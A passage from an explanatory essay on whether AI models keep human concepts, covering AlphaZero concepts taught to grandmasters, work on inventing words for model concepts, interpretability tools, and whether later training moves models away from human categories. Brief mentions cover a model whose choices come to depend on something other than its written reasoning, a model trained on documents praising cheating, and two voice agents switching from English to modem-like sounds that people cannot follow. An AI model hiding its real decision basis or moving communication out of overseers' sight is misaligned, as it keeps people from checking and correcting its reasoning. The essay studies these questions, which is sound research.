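All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have picked up AlphaZero's general style without learning the particular concepts.

One concept involved gaining space on both sides of the board while restricting the opponent's pieces. In one puzzle, it led AlphaZero to plan a pawn advance that exposed its king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the four earlier puzzles for that concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

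The grandmasters could discuss such plans in ordinary chess terms once they had seen them. The researchers found that this concept was closely related to the human concepts of space and recapturing a piece. They think AlphaZero differs from people largely in which concepts it prioritizes in a given position. People learn early to get the king to safety, while AlphaZero more readily puts space and activity first.

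So a learner without text can arrive at many human categories and also form others that experts can partly understand. But Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another learner could pick up, so we can't tell from their results whether the discarded candidates were noise, were specific to a single position, or included useful concepts that are hard to teach.

### New words for machine concepts

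The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had a word for what AlphaZero was doing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent such words. They assume that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where the same word seems to fit both the human and the machine category.

Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, so the name seems reasonable. But the name can lead people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by "sentiment". A new word would remind them to check where the unit's behavior differs from their own concept.

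Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept that existing words can describe anything at length, but they point out that nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to describe one each time. They also disagree with those who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve, arguing that a machine that surpasses people will have concepts that people lack. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans support this argument, though the grandmasters' progress suggests that experts can close some of the gap.

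Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the proposal to the test. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and left every other part of the model unchanged. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers of the desired kind. They measured success by how much of the distance to those answers the word covered:

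score = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in the training answers − usual result)

The training answers for one word averaged 1.2 sentences, compared with 42.9 for the model's usual answers. The word closed 98 percent of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. The average score across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, was 92 percent.

The researchers then asked the model to describe each new word in English and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions scored 83 percent on average, so existing vocabulary did nearly as well as the new words. But people had chosen these concepts and already had names for them, so a better test of the argument would use a concept that originated in the model. The closest example was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Gemma could learn this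 word from a new embedding, but generally not from a few examples in the prompt.

Single words from the model did much worse than its descriptions. The first synonym it offered scored only 25 percent on average. But one of its odder synonyms, "lack", which it gave for the new word that produced one-sentence answers, did shorten answers. When the researchers asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

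No English speaker would expect "lack" to mean "brief". Both models come from Google, so they may share the training that produced the effect. Even so, the example shows that a model can respond to an ordinary word in a way people would not predict from its meaning, and someone reading the model's English may not notice.

### Features that may have no name

The same problem affects attempts to look inside models. Chlapanis and colleagues started with people's ratings of words, so they could find only features that people had a scale for. This method can show that human categories are present in a model, but not what share of the model's features they make up.

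Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into features without needing human categories. People usually label the features afterwards, though, and are more likely to notice and report one that fits a familiar word. In *From Found to Designed* (2026), Shani reports that only a fraction of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Those that do reappear are concentrated among the features that matter most to how the network functions. A feature that resists description could therefore be a category people lack, or an accident of one training run.

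Newer tools translate a model's activity into words. Some produce whole sentences about what the activity represents. Another, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. Sutradhar and Roger used it to check whether words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up while their model was using an implanted falsehood. These words came up often in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one.

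Such translations are useful for checking whether a model represents something people already have a word for. For anything else, the tool can only give the nearest human description. For example, a grouping of wind and pressure readings that no language names might be translated as "storm", which would look like evidence that the model has a human category.

### A lasting base or a starting point

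One reading of this evidence is that human categories last because a model learns them from so much text that later training mostly selects among them, as alignment training seems to do with concepts, or builds on them. Jose and Stastny's model still generalised as if cheating belonged with other misconduct, despite documents that praised cheating. Reinforcement learning can also reward only what a model already does sometimes, and a model trained on text begins by acting on the human categories it has learned.

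On the other reading, human categories are a starting point that a model can move away from in later training. A reward for winning does not favour a human concept over one that wins more often, and AlphaZero found plans that contradict what chess players teach each other. The ship experiment shows that a model can also keep writing in human terms while its choices come to depend on something else.

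Models that stop communicating in human language may still keep its categories. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice programs recognised each other as AI and switched from English to modem-like sounds. They consider the switch reasonable, since human speech carries only about 39 bits per second and machines have no such limit. But the programs could send the same English words as beeps, which would preserve every category. Xie and Alanwar also accept that if models stop using language internally, people will find it harder to check their reasoning.

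Researchers could use chess to test whether categories learned from text survive later training. They could train one network on a library of chess books and give another no text, then have both learn from the same long course of self-play. If the first network still weighed king safety as the books do, even where this made it lose games, its inherited categories would have survived. If both networks ended up with the same concepts, the books would have helped the first network only early in training.
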